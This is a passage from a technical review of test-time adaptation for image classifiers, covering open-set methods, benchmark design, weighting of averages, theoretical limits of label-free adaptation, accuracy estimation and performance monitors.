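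Adding the angular loss to entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7% and AUROC from 81.8% to 85.6%. Adding the length loss then raised AUROC to 93.8% but lowered accuracy to 84.3%, which is no better than UniEnt's accuracy, so the conflict between the two tasks is smaller but still there. It is unlikely to disappear, because ROSETTA sorts the inputs into the same two groups and still shortens the features of known inputs that it puts in the wrong one. On street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, ROSETTA improved on Tent by at most a quarter of a point in mIoU, the usual measure of overlap with the correct labels.

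### Prototypes with an uncertainty score

UAPA, from Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tries to sort the inputs better by combining two scores. One is distance from the nearest class prototype, much as in UniEnt. The other estimates how much evidence the model has for any class at all. It turns each class score h_c into a positive number and adds them up:

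U = C / Σ_c (softplus(h_c) + 1)

Here C is the number of classes, and softplus(h) = log(1 + e^h) is close to h for large scores and close to 0 for very negative ones. When all the scores are low, the sum is small and the uncertainty U is high. Suppose the corkscrew's four scores are 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.4, which give roughly the probabilities above. U is then about 0.51. If another image has scores that are each 5 higher, its probabilities are the same but U is about 0.16. U can therefore distinguish an image that resembles none of the classes from one that resembles several at once. Hu and colleagues warn that U isn't a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, because it depends on the level of the raw scores, which ordinary training doesn't constrain.

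Like UniEnt, UAPA lowers entropy for inputs that are likely known and raises it for those that are likely unknown. It also stores features of the likely known inputs and uses them to update a second set of class prototypes after every ten batches that contain such inputs. Another loss pulls known inputs towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes unknown ones away from the nearest prototype.

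The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10-C mixed equally with corrupted house numbers, all with the same type of network.

| Method | Accuracy on known | AUROC | Unknown accepted at 95% | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| New statistics | 84.2% | 80.4% | 76.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| CoTTA | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72.4% | Gao and colleagues |
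| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 95.9% | Gao and colleagues |
| Lee and colleagues' filter | 84.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | Gao and colleagues |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.3% | 36.7% | Gao and colleagues |
| ROSETTA | 84.3% | 93.8% | 29.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ROSETTA | 84.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 96.2% | 13.6% | Hu and colleagues |

The remedies recover the accuracy that Tent lost, but on the known classes they do only about as well as new normalization statistics alone. Their main gain is in rejecting inputs from unknown classes. The entropy step adds more accuracy on harder data. On ImageNet-C, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of 43.6% with new statistics, 45.8% with Tent and 48.0% with ROSETTA. CoTTA, which has no means of handling unknown classes, did well on CIFAR-10-C, but on Tiny-ImageNet-C its accuracy fell to 12.7%, compared with 22.3% for the source model.

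The two ROSETTA rows differ by almost nine points of AUROC, perhaps partly because Hu and colleagues used batches of 100 images while Zhao and colleagues used 200. A lead of one or two points in this literature is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

UAPA's advantage also comes less from its new sorting score than from its prototype updates. When Hu and colleagues replaced the score with UniEnt's two-hump method and kept the rest, average AUROC over the two CIFAR sets fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Removing the prototype updates instead lowered it to 90.2%.

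### Sorting inputs with a disturbed model

All of these methods have to decide which inputs are unknown using a model that the shift has already disrupted. A mug in thick fog may be far from every class prototype, as the corkscrew is, and the model may be unsure about both. Hu and colleagues call this the central difficulty, along with unknown inputs that the model classifies confidently. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) likewise found that the entropies of known and unknown inputs overlap on CIFAR-10-C.

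Li and Shelhamer tested the filters directly, counting a known input as correct only if the method accepted it and labeled it correctly. Lee and colleagues' filter rejected 52.6% of the unknown inputs, little better than a coin toss, and its accuracy on known inputs was 52.0%. It may have done badly because these experiments reset the model after each corruption, which gave the adapted model less time to diverge from the source model. UniEnt rejected 77.0% of the unknown inputs, but its accuracy on known inputs fell to 68.5%, from about 85% when it rejected nothing. SAR's entropy cutoff rejected only 9.0% of the unknown inputs.

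When a method sorts test images into known and unknown classes, the known images it wrongly excludes tend to be ones the model misclassifies. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Alignment*, ran a sorting method on images damaged by noise, motion blur, fog and low contrast. Their counts imply that it put about 40% of the images from known classes in the unknown group. The model misclassified roughly 74% of those, compared with 25% of the known images that were sorted correctly. Any method that learns only from the likely known group would therefore learn mostly from images the model could already classify.

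*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) argues that severe corruption moves the features of known and unknown inputs into the same region, so a method should undo the corruption before separating them. Its method, DOCO, adds a few learned vectors to the input of a vision transformer. It processes each batch with the vectors learned so far and uses the distance from the class prototypes to split the images into likely known and likely unknown. Using only the likely known images, it then adjusts the vectors so that the means and standard deviations of the features return to those of the training data. It applies the new vectors to the likely unknown images too, because the same corruption, such as fog, affects both groups. A bad split gives bad vectors, which make the next split worse, but a good split can improve later ones.

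Bian and colleagues show that undoing the corruption in this sense doesn't guarantee correct labels. For example, if four classes have features at the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a shift reverses the sign of every feature, the means, the standard deviations and the similarities between images don't change. DOCO's loss is therefore zero, yet every image is now at the opposite class's point. Before the model goes into use, their own method trains a small correcting network on labelled pairs of clean and artificially damaged training images. Added to a modified DOCO, it raised accuracy on known images from 54.1% to 61.0% and AUROC from 73.0% to 78.1%. This advance training goes beyond fully test-time adaptation, and it prepares the model only for changes that its developers can simulate.

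Another option is to use a frozen model to help separate known from unknown inputs. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for models like CLIP, existing adaptation methods often did worse than the frozen model because unknown inputs hurt more than known inputs helped. Its method trains a separate detector, using the frozen model's outputs as labels. Adaptation can't corrupt these labels, but shifts such as fog can still make them wrong, because the frozen model hasn't adapted to them.

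Unknown classes that resemble known ones are even harder to reject than house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of the classes in the CIFAR sets as unknown, AUROC was 64.3% for UAPA and 61.2% for Tent. On ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O, Li and Shelhamer measured an AUROC of 43.5% for the source model and 50.1% for UniEnt, which is about chance. But similar unknown classes lower accuracy less than dissimilar ones do. Tent's best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.9% with no unknown inputs, 87.2% with images from CIFAR-100 and 85.3% with house numbers.

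Nearly all of these tests use corruption, a nuisance shift. Sorting known from unknown inputs can go wrong in a different way when the known classes undergo a semantic shift. Li and Shelhamer adapted models to the artistic renderings of ImageNet-R, with ImageNet-O photographs as the unknown inputs. UniEnt's AUROC was 39.2%, so it usually ranked the unknown photograph as more familiar than the known rendering, probably because the photograph was closer in style to the training data. SoTTA, which learns only from high-confidence inputs, reached 78.0% on this test, though on CIFAR-10-C it did worse than the source model (68.1% against 77.9%).

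Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal in video. They took a model trained on recordings of people doing actions such as walking and jumping, and tested it on cartoon characters doing the same things, with kitchen videos as the unknown class. The source model's AUROC was 22.5% and UniEnt's was 31.9%. The method in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), which adjusts the entropy objective for each input, reached 60.3%, and 63.4% with ROSETTA's losses added. Even the best of these systems classified only 44.5% of the cartoons correctly.

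## How benchmarks mix the kinds of shift

Corruption benchmarks change one thing at a time, but most other test sets consist of new pictures, and collecting new pictures changes several things at once. Researchers average scores over these test sets, so a method's average score depends partly on which kinds of shift they include.

### What each test set changes

Papers usually treat ImageNet-R as a test of artistic style. Its images came from Flickr searches for words such as "cartoons", "origami", "tattoos", "toys" and "sculptures", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). The set therefore contains photographs of solid objects as well as drawings, so a mug may appear as a toy with a handle and a rim or as a few drawn lines.

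ImageNet-R also changes the classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced it with only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because renderings of some things, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renderings of others, such as radiators. The selection was also meant to spare annotators from having to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. In Huang and colleagues' tests, CLIP scores 74.0% on ImageNet-R and only 66.7% on ImageNet's own photographs. The shorter list of more distinct classes probably explains much of that gap. For a classifier trained on all 1,000 classes, the absence of the other 800 at test time is label shift, which alone can make statistics adaptation fail.

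ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with about 50 pictures of each. Despite its name, it also includes paintings and illustrations, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats the content of ImageNet-Sketch as roughly a subset of ImageNet-R's, so an average over both sets counts drawings twice.

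ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which tend to show hidden objects, odd angles or positions, and unusual brightness. Most of these are nuisance shifts, but nobody chose the proportions, and selecting with a different network would have produced a different mixture. ImageNetV2 was an attempt to repeat the original ImageNet collection, so its shift consists of unintended differences.

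The 126-class version of DomainNet varies image style, but the objects also differ between styles. Photographs make up 48% of its images, so averaging over all images gives a different result from averaging the four styles with equal weight.

ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint together. *ObjectNet Dataset* criticises the benchmark because its cluttered scenes also mix recognising an object with finding it. If an image labelled "mug" also shows a kettle and the model answers "kettle", the benchmark may count an error. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images belong to classes it shares with ImageNet.

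| Test set | Images | Classes | Intended change | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Style and material | Which classes appear |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Style | Source of the pictures |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Difficulty for a ResNet-50 | Occlusion, angle, position and light, in unplanned proportions |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | None | Details of collection |
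| DomainNet, 126 classes | 145,145 | 126 | Style | The objects, and the number of images per style |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 113 | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Clutter, and which classes appear |

### Averages over a suite

Huang and colleagues' "natural shifts" average gives equal weight to the first four sets in the table. BCA gained only 0.4 points on it because a loss of 10.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch nearly cancelled gains of 8.2 on ImageNet-A, 2.2 on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on ImageNet-R. If every image counted equally instead, BCA would show a loss of about 4 points, because ImageNet-Sketch supplies half of the images.

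Their average over ten specialised collections has a similar problem. The collections include car models, textures, indoor scenes, single video frames and satellite pictures. TDA gained 2.7 points on average, but 44% of the total gain came from the satellite pictures.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. On the same CLIP model, DeYO gained 9.47 points on corrupted images and 0.66 on natural shifts, while TPS gained 1.92 and 5.81. If the two families count equally, DeYO's average gain is

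(9.47 + 0.66)/2 ≈ 5.1

If each of the 15 corruptions and each of the four natural sets counts once, it is

(15 × 9.47 + 4 × 0.66)/19 ≈ 7.6

Someone could just as reasonably treat ImageNet-C as one data set among five, which gives 2.4.

| Weighting | Share given to corruption | DeYO | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each corruption and each natural set counts once | 79% | +7.6 | +2.7 |
| Each family counts once | 50% | +5.1 | +3.9 |
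| ImageNet-C is one of five data sets | 20% | +2.4 | +5.0 |

All three rows use the same models and predictions. DeYO does better than TPS when corruption gets more than about 41% of the weight, and worse otherwise. The right weighting depends on the application. Someone running cameras outdoors should weight fog heavily, but the corruption results matter little for sorting a museum's drawings.

### Which shifts researchers test

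Most experiments on test-time adaptation have used corrupted data. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the shifts tested in the papers that introduced 11 well-known methods. Nine papers used synthetic corruption, five used a change of domain (such as photographs to paintings), and one used label shift. Yu and colleagues (2023) observed that most online methods, which adapt as the data arrive, had been tested only on corrupted images.

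Corrupting clean images is convenient because the labels carry over and the experimenter controls the severity. It has also shaped how researchers define the problem. Danda and colleagues formalise covariate shift by assuming that some function turns each shifted image back into its clean original, up to a small random error. This assumption suits a foggy photograph of a mug but not a pencil drawing, which has no clean original.

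Testing a method only on corrupted images can hide its benefits on other kinds of shift. T3A, for example, adjusts only a network's final classifier. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it was the best online method on Office-Home, where it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 63.8%. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, it lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 37.7%.

### One benchmark for many shifts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues built the Test-Time Adaptation Benchmark (TTAB) to test ten methods on the same range of shifts. They describe each image by a set of attributes, such as its style and its label. A shift changes either how often attribute values occur or how the attributes are correlated.

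They also used the true test labels, which wouldn't be available in practice, to choose the learning rate and number of steps for each method. The results are therefore closer to the best each method could do than to what it would achieve in real use. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. SHOT updates the whole feature extractor and leaves the final classifier fixed. MEMO makes altered copies of one image and updates the model to lower the entropy of its average prediction across them. In these experiments, MEMO resets the model after each image.

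| Test set | What changes | Source model | New statistics | Tent | SHOT | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected photographs | 12.8% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Office-Home | Style | 39.2% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| PACS | Style | 39.5% | 27.6% | 22.7% | 17.8% | 39.4% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Background | 29.1% | 38.1% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 34.3% |
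| CIFAR-10, strongly skewed classes | Class frequencies | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 39.1% | 0.1% |
| ColoredMNIST | Which colour goes with which label | 85.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 84.9% |

No method handled every shift, even when the labels were used to choose its settings. Tent halved the error on corrupted images, but it increased the error nearly tenfold on clean images with heavily skewed classes. MEMO did very well on the skewed classes but worsened results on Waterbirds. On ColoredMNIST, where random guessing gives 50%, the best result from any method was 67.1%.

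The source model did almost equally badly on the two style sets, but new statistics removed 30% of the errors on PACS and none on Office-Home. The "style" label covers more than one kind of shift. PACS contains 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, according to *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Office-Home includes both product pictures and everyday photographs, so two of its 12 transfers go from one kind of photograph to another, where the background probably changes more than the style.

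### Separating new classes from new styles

Researchers who study unknown classes have tried harder to isolate semantic shift. If the unknown classes also come from a different source, a high AUROC may only reflect the difference in source.

*ImageNet-OOD* therefore takes its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. It leaves out every class that is broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. It also leaves out all living things, because the underlying word hierarchy classifies them inconsistently. Another 20 hours went into picking out classes that people can tell apart by eye, which excluded pairs like violin and viola. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The older ImageNet-O, which Li and Shelhamer used in their adaptation tests, contains "pastry dough" as an unknown class although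 "dough" is a known one.

The study ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The simplest uses the model's highest class probability as the score. The table gives AUROC for telling the 637 unknown classes from known classes in four forms.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Renderings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
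| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

When the known classes were sketches, every detector usually ranked a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one. The newer detectors made this mistake more often than the simplest one. They had scored better than it on an earlier benchmark built from another source of pictures, where one of them, ASH-B, beat it by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 0.3 points lower than the simplest detector.

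Renderings might lie further from the training images than the unknown classes do, so the researchers compared groups of images at similar distances from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. Three newer detectors still reacted more strongly to the renderings. The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence that it showed an ostrich was still 98%, but ViM ranked the original photograph above 99% of the unknown images and the zoomed-in version above only 62%.

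Detectors gave the strangest results on networks with random parameters, which have no familiar classes because they were never trained. The detectors scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD itself, they performed at chance, as they should. Detectors evidently measure, in part, the raw statistics of the image.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the yes-or-no division between known and unknown images with a graded one. They argue that asking how different an image must be to count as unknown is like asking how many grains make a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, sorts ImageNet-21K images into 64 groups, using eight levels of difference in content and eight in style.

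The sorting relies on CLIP, which maps captions and images to vectors in the same space. Long and colleagues wrote captions that combined many objects with many styles. They learned a rotation of CLIP's vectors so that changing a caption's object mainly changed the first half of the vector, and changing its style mainly changed the second half. The same rotation gives each image one vector for content and one for style. The distance from each of these vectors to its nearest counterpart in ImageNet sets the image's two levels.

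Their results look like the opposite of ImageNet-OOD's. For the highest class probability, each extra level of content changed AUROC by 5.6 points and each extra level of style changed it by 2.0. Most of the other detectors showed the same pattern. The exceptions included RankFeat, whose AUROC changed by 0.8 points per level for both content and style.

The two findings are compatible because content levels and style levels aren't on a common scale. The content levels run from subspecies of familiar animals to objects like gaskets, but the style levels differ little because nearly all of ImageNet-21K consists of ordinary photographs. Mild changes of style had made unknown classes harder to detect. When Long and colleagues generated pictures in more extreme styles, such as paper cuts, the effect reversed for many detectors, presumably because the style itself now looked unfamiliar.

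Both benchmarks test detectors, so they provide little direct evidence about adaptation. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) introduces a later benchmark, EvoShift-Bench, for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new tasks. It separates seven kinds of change in what the labels mean. In some, a class splits in two or two classes merge, and the seventh combines a change of meaning with a change of appearance. In work on continual adaptation, Maharana and colleagues still describe the combination of unknown classes and changed appearance as a largely open problem.

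### Why full separation is hard

Whether an image shows a new class depends on how broadly we interpret the training classes, as with the trucks that may or may not count as cars. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a model trained to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat is an unknown class for this model, but if the model has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, the cat is a familiar class in a new form. The paper removes such ambiguous classes from its benchmark, which gives a clean test but leaves out cases that a deployed model will meet.

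Style and class also depend on each other. People draw strawberries more often than radiators, so a large collection of drawings has a different class mix from a collection of photographs. Discarding some drawings could make the proportions match, but the remaining radiators would still be ones that people chose to draw.

Generated images may not cleanly separate semantic from covariate shift, even though a program can render any object in any style. Long and colleagues found that most detectors did better on generated images than on real ones when the intended shift was small. They suspect that generated images differ from real ones even when content and style match, which would mean that using them to change one factor also introduces another.

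A semantic shift, in the sense used here, is also hard to separate into content and style because a single change can affect both. Long and colleagues' method assigns content to one half of a vector and style to the other. In a pencil drawing of a mug, the style changes the handle, which identifies the mug, so the change belongs to both halves. Fog over a photograph is easier to assign to one half, which may be another reason corruption benchmarks are so popular.

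### Reporting results by condition

Since mixtures are unavoidable, papers should publish the result for every condition next to any average. For DeYO on CLIP, that would mean reporting accuracy on each of the 15 corruptions and four natural sets, beside the source model's accuracy. Readers could then weight the conditions to suit their own use.

An average also hides how often a method does harm. The harm rate is the share of conditions in which the adapted model does worse than the source model. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C study, Tent's harm rate was 8% (6 of 75 conditions). Huang and colleagues give figures for each corruption, so the harm rate can also be calculated for CLIP. The table includes DoTA, which keeps a running estimate of how each class's features are distributed.

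| Method | Average change on ImageNet-C | Corruptions with harm | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | +2.4 points | 0 of 15 | +1.8 points |
| TPS | +1.9 | 3 of 15 | −2.8 |
| DoTA | +0.3 | 6 of 15 | −8.2 |
| TPT | 0.0 | 3 of 15 | −4.5 |
| ZERO | −2.6 | 12 of 15 | −9.8 |

TPT lost about four points on each kind of noise and gained a little on everything else, so its average change is close to zero. A harm rate can also be misleading, because it counts similar conditions separately. TPS harmed the model on 3 of 15 corruptions, but those three were Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are similar enough that they arguably count as one failure. Listing the harmed conditions by name avoids having to decide how to count them.

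Comparisons between kinds of shift also need matched difficulty, so that the source model starts at about the same accuracy on each. CLIP starts at 57.2% on the natural shifts and 25.5% on the corruptions. BATCLIP gained 0.3 points on the natural shifts and 5.4 on the corruptions, but just 0.9 on brightness, the only corruption where CLIP starts near 57%. This suggests that some of the difference in gains comes from difficulty rather than the kind of shift, though one corruption is weak evidence.

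Difficulty doesn't fully explain how much adaptation helps. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 started at similar accuracy on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-C averaged over all severities, but recomputing its normalization statistics on test data raised accuracy about three times as much on ImageNet-C. Experimenters could routinely make such comparisons by choosing the corruption severity at which the unadapted model is as accurate as it is on sketches.

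Finally, papers should state how they chose a method's settings. When Huang and colleagues tested TPS on ImageNet-A, its accuracy differed by 7.1 points between the best and worst learning rates they tried, more than TPS's average gain on natural shifts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes tuning on the four ImageNet-C corruptions that the standard test leaves out, then keeping those settings for all other data sets. That is fair to every method, although a learning rate that suits noise may be wrong for drawings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings and found that only those using some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the pre-training data, worked consistently.

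## Judging without labels whether adaptation will help

No procedure that receives only unlabelled inputs can guarantee that adaptation will help, however many inputs it gets. Suppose two shops use the same model to classify household objects in the same 1,000 photographs, 200 of which show a lidded cup. The model labels the cups "mug" before adaptation and "flask" after it. It labels 720 of the other 800 photographs correctly both before and after. If the first shop counts lidded cups as mugs and the second counts them as flasks, adaptation lowers accuracy from 92% to 72% in the first shop and raises it from 72% to 92% in the second.

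Any score or stopping rule computed from the photographs and the model's outputs gives the same result in both shops, so a rule that permits the helpful update also permits the harmful one. More generally, if an adaptation method changes the answers on a share d of the inputs, accuracy could rise or fall by as much as d, depending on the correct labels. A method that is certain to do no harm must therefore leave every answer unchanged, which means it can't help either.

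### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The lidded cup is a case of concept shift, but formal covariate shift has the same problem. Suppose the 200 disputed images are pencil drawings of a plain cylinder, and the training set contained no drawings. Both "mug" and "flask" are equally compatible with every training label. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved results of this kind for algorithms that have the labelled training data as well as unlabelled test inputs, which is more than a fully test-time method gets. They showed that covariate shift is not enough to guarantee that adaptation works, even if we also assume either that the training and test inputs are distributed similarly or that some classifier available to the algorithm does well on both. They also found pairs of tasks that the algorithm cannot distinguish, where reweighting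 the training examples greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the training and test inputs are similar and covariate shift holds, but the best classifier for the training data fails completely on the test data. In a simple version, inputs are positions on a line, and a classifier can choose only one cut-off point. Training inputs lie at even positions and are all mugs, while test inputs lie at odd positions and are all flasks. Each position has one fixed label, so P(y|x) never changes. The best classifier for the training data answers "mug" everywhere, so it is wrong on every test input.

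With enough assumptions, a guarantee is possible. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound on the test error of a classifier fitted to the training data:

test error ≤ best training error + sampling error + D_label + D_input

D_label is the average difference between the old and new labelling rules over the training inputs. D_input is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the best training error is 5%, the sampling error is 2%, D_label is 0 and D_input is 0.1, the test error is at most 17%. Drawings and photographs don't overlap, so D_input is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Unlabelled inputs can give information about D_input but not about D_label.

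Unlabelled data are more useful under pure label shift. Suppose the model labels 90% of mugs and 20% of flasks "mug", and these rates stay fixed. If it labels 34% of the test images "mug", the true share of mugs π satisfies

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34

so π is 20%, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82%. No one had to label a test image. But if the images are drawings, the 90% and 20% may no longer apply, and the calculation gives a precise wrong answer. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes the general point that estimating test error without test labels requires simplifying assumptions about the shift.

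*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, even under favourable assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, so such inputs are provably useful.

### Predictions that flip during adaptation

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, looked for a usable signal in how entropy minimisation changes a model over time. They ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on many kinds of image corruption. In over 98% of cases the test features formed tighter clusters, whether accuracy was rising or falling. The clusters stayed close to the average training features of their classes while accuracy rose, but later drifted away. In that later phase, the change in this distance correlated at −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

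They also tested whether Tent learns mainly from images that the model already classifies correctly. On images with moderate noise, they removed all the correctly classified ones, 45% of the set, before adapting. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 after adapting on the full set. Confident, correct predictions therefore matter less than the usual motivation for entropy minimisation suggests.

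Measuring the drift requires training data, so Press and colleagues use a substitute. They record the model's labels for 1,000 test images, adapt it for 1,000 steps, and count the labels that have changed. Well-clustered images should rarely change label, and clustering goes with accuracy. Each flip counts in proportion to how confident the model was in its original answer compared with its other answers. A fitted curve converts the total W into an accuracy estimate:

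accuracy (%) = 0.00036 W² − 0.32 W + 75.66

With no flips, the estimate is about 76%, and with W = 100 it is about 47%. They fitted the curve to clean images and a few types of noise, then applied it to 23 other test sets. The average error was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The table compares the curve with using the model's average confidence as the estimate.

| Test set | What changes | Error using average confidence | Error using flips |
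|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | 10.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Stylized ImageNet | Texture and style | 31.6 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style | 22.3 | 1.7 |
| Cartoon and drawing sets | Style | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Hard photographs | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| NINCO | Unknown classes | 50.3 | 18.1 |

Counting how often predictions flip during adaptation gave good accuracy estimates on most style changes, although the curve that converts flips to accuracy was fitted on noise corruptions. The errors were large on ImageNet-A and NINCO. A ResNet-50 gets almost nothing right on either set, so the estimates must have been about 20 points too high. Both errors arise because a wrong answer that stays the same throughout adaptation produces no flip and so counts as evidence of accuracy.

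The estimate also concerns the source model, so it doesn't directly show whether adaptation will help. An estimate of 40% might mean that there is plenty of room to improve, or that the model is wrong too often to learn from its own predictions.

### Agreement between models

Another signal is how often different models give the same answer on the same inputs. Earlier work found that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data is often linearly related to accuracy on familiar data after both are transformed by the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹. The agreement rates of pairs of models often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on familiar data.

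This fails on some shifts. Models with 92 to 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images had anywhere from 10 to 50% accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Kim, Sun and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adaptation restores the linear relationship. R², the share of variation that the line explains, rose from 0.39 to 1.0 for accuracy and from 0.18 to 1.0 for agreement after adaptation with Tent. The average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. On photographs from wildlife cameras, R² for accuracy rose less, from 0.31 to 0.79.

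The theory behind this covers a simple case with two classes, a linear classifier and normally distributed features. If the shift multiplies the class means by α and the spread by γ, without changing their directions, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 1.6, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have about 79% on the new data. Kim and colleagues measured the features of noisy images before and after adaptation. Afterward, the directions of the means and spreads nearly matched those of clean images, so the remaining shift was close to a pure rescaling.

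The linear relationship held whether adaptation raised or lowered accuracy, so it could in principle reveal harm. It can also be used to choose settings without test labels, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images the chosen settings came within one percentage point of the best accuracy. But judging whether adaptation helped also requires estimating the source model's accuracy. On the noisy images, that estimate was off by 12 points on average, so an apparent gain of 8 points could be a loss. The method also needs several models and labelled data from the original conditions.

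Agreement between models is misleading when they share an error. If they all learned mugs from photographs with visible handles, they may all label a drawing of a mug with a hidden handle "flask". Such a drawing probably changes the direction of the mug features, and the theory fails under that condition. Agreement can also mislead when the images include unknown classes, because two models with no corkscrew class can both label a corkscrew "flask".

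Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, compare a single model's predictions on altered versions of each image. They randomly change the channel means and standard deviations in the first layer, which mostly encode style, and count how many versions keep the original label. If 18 of 20 do, the initial confidence is 90%. The method lowers this if the model shows signs of collapse. On corrupted images, its calibration error was on average 13 points lower than that of earlier calibration methods. The method assumes that style is independent of content and irrelevant to the label. In a pencil drawing, style and content are not independent, and the model may give the same wrong label for every version.

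### Alarms and limits on updates

A monitor watches a model over time and raises an alarm when performance seems to have dropped too far. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built one that keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level, 20% in their tests. It needs 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions. For each input, it computes the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the highest class probability. For classification error, the main bound is roughly

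test error ≥ U − C

where U is the share of test inputs with uncertainty above a threshold, and C is the share of the original examples that exceed the threshold although the model is right. If U is 40% and C is 5%, the test error is at least 35%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the source model's error on the original data by a set margin, usually 5 points.

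The alarm went off within 25 steps for Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT under severe noise. It did not go off on clean images or on satellite photographs, where error rose but remained within the margin. It also detected a drop in accuracy on school portraits taken in later years than the training data, where changes in hair and clothes make the shift partly semantic. For methods that adapt only the final classifier, uncertainty was a poor signal and the alarm failed under severe shift. Using the distance to the nearest class prototype instead gave much tighter bounds.

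The alarm is least useful when the model is confidently wrong. If the model classifies every drawing with 95% confidence and gets about half of them wrong, U is close to zero and the alarm does not go off. Collapse also produces confident errors, yet the monitor detected the collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused with a very high learning rate, probably because they reset the threshold at each step by running the adapted model on the labelled original examples. A collapsed model fails on those too, whereas a model that only misclassifies drawings still does well on them. The bound also depends on an assumption about how often the model is uncertain but right, and checking that assumption requires test labels.

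Even a correct alarm doesn't mean that adaptation did harm. The monitor compares the adapted model's error with the source model's error on the original data, not on the new data. Under severe noise the alarm went off for Tent, which usually raises accuracy on such images. Switching adaptation off could therefore lower accuracy.

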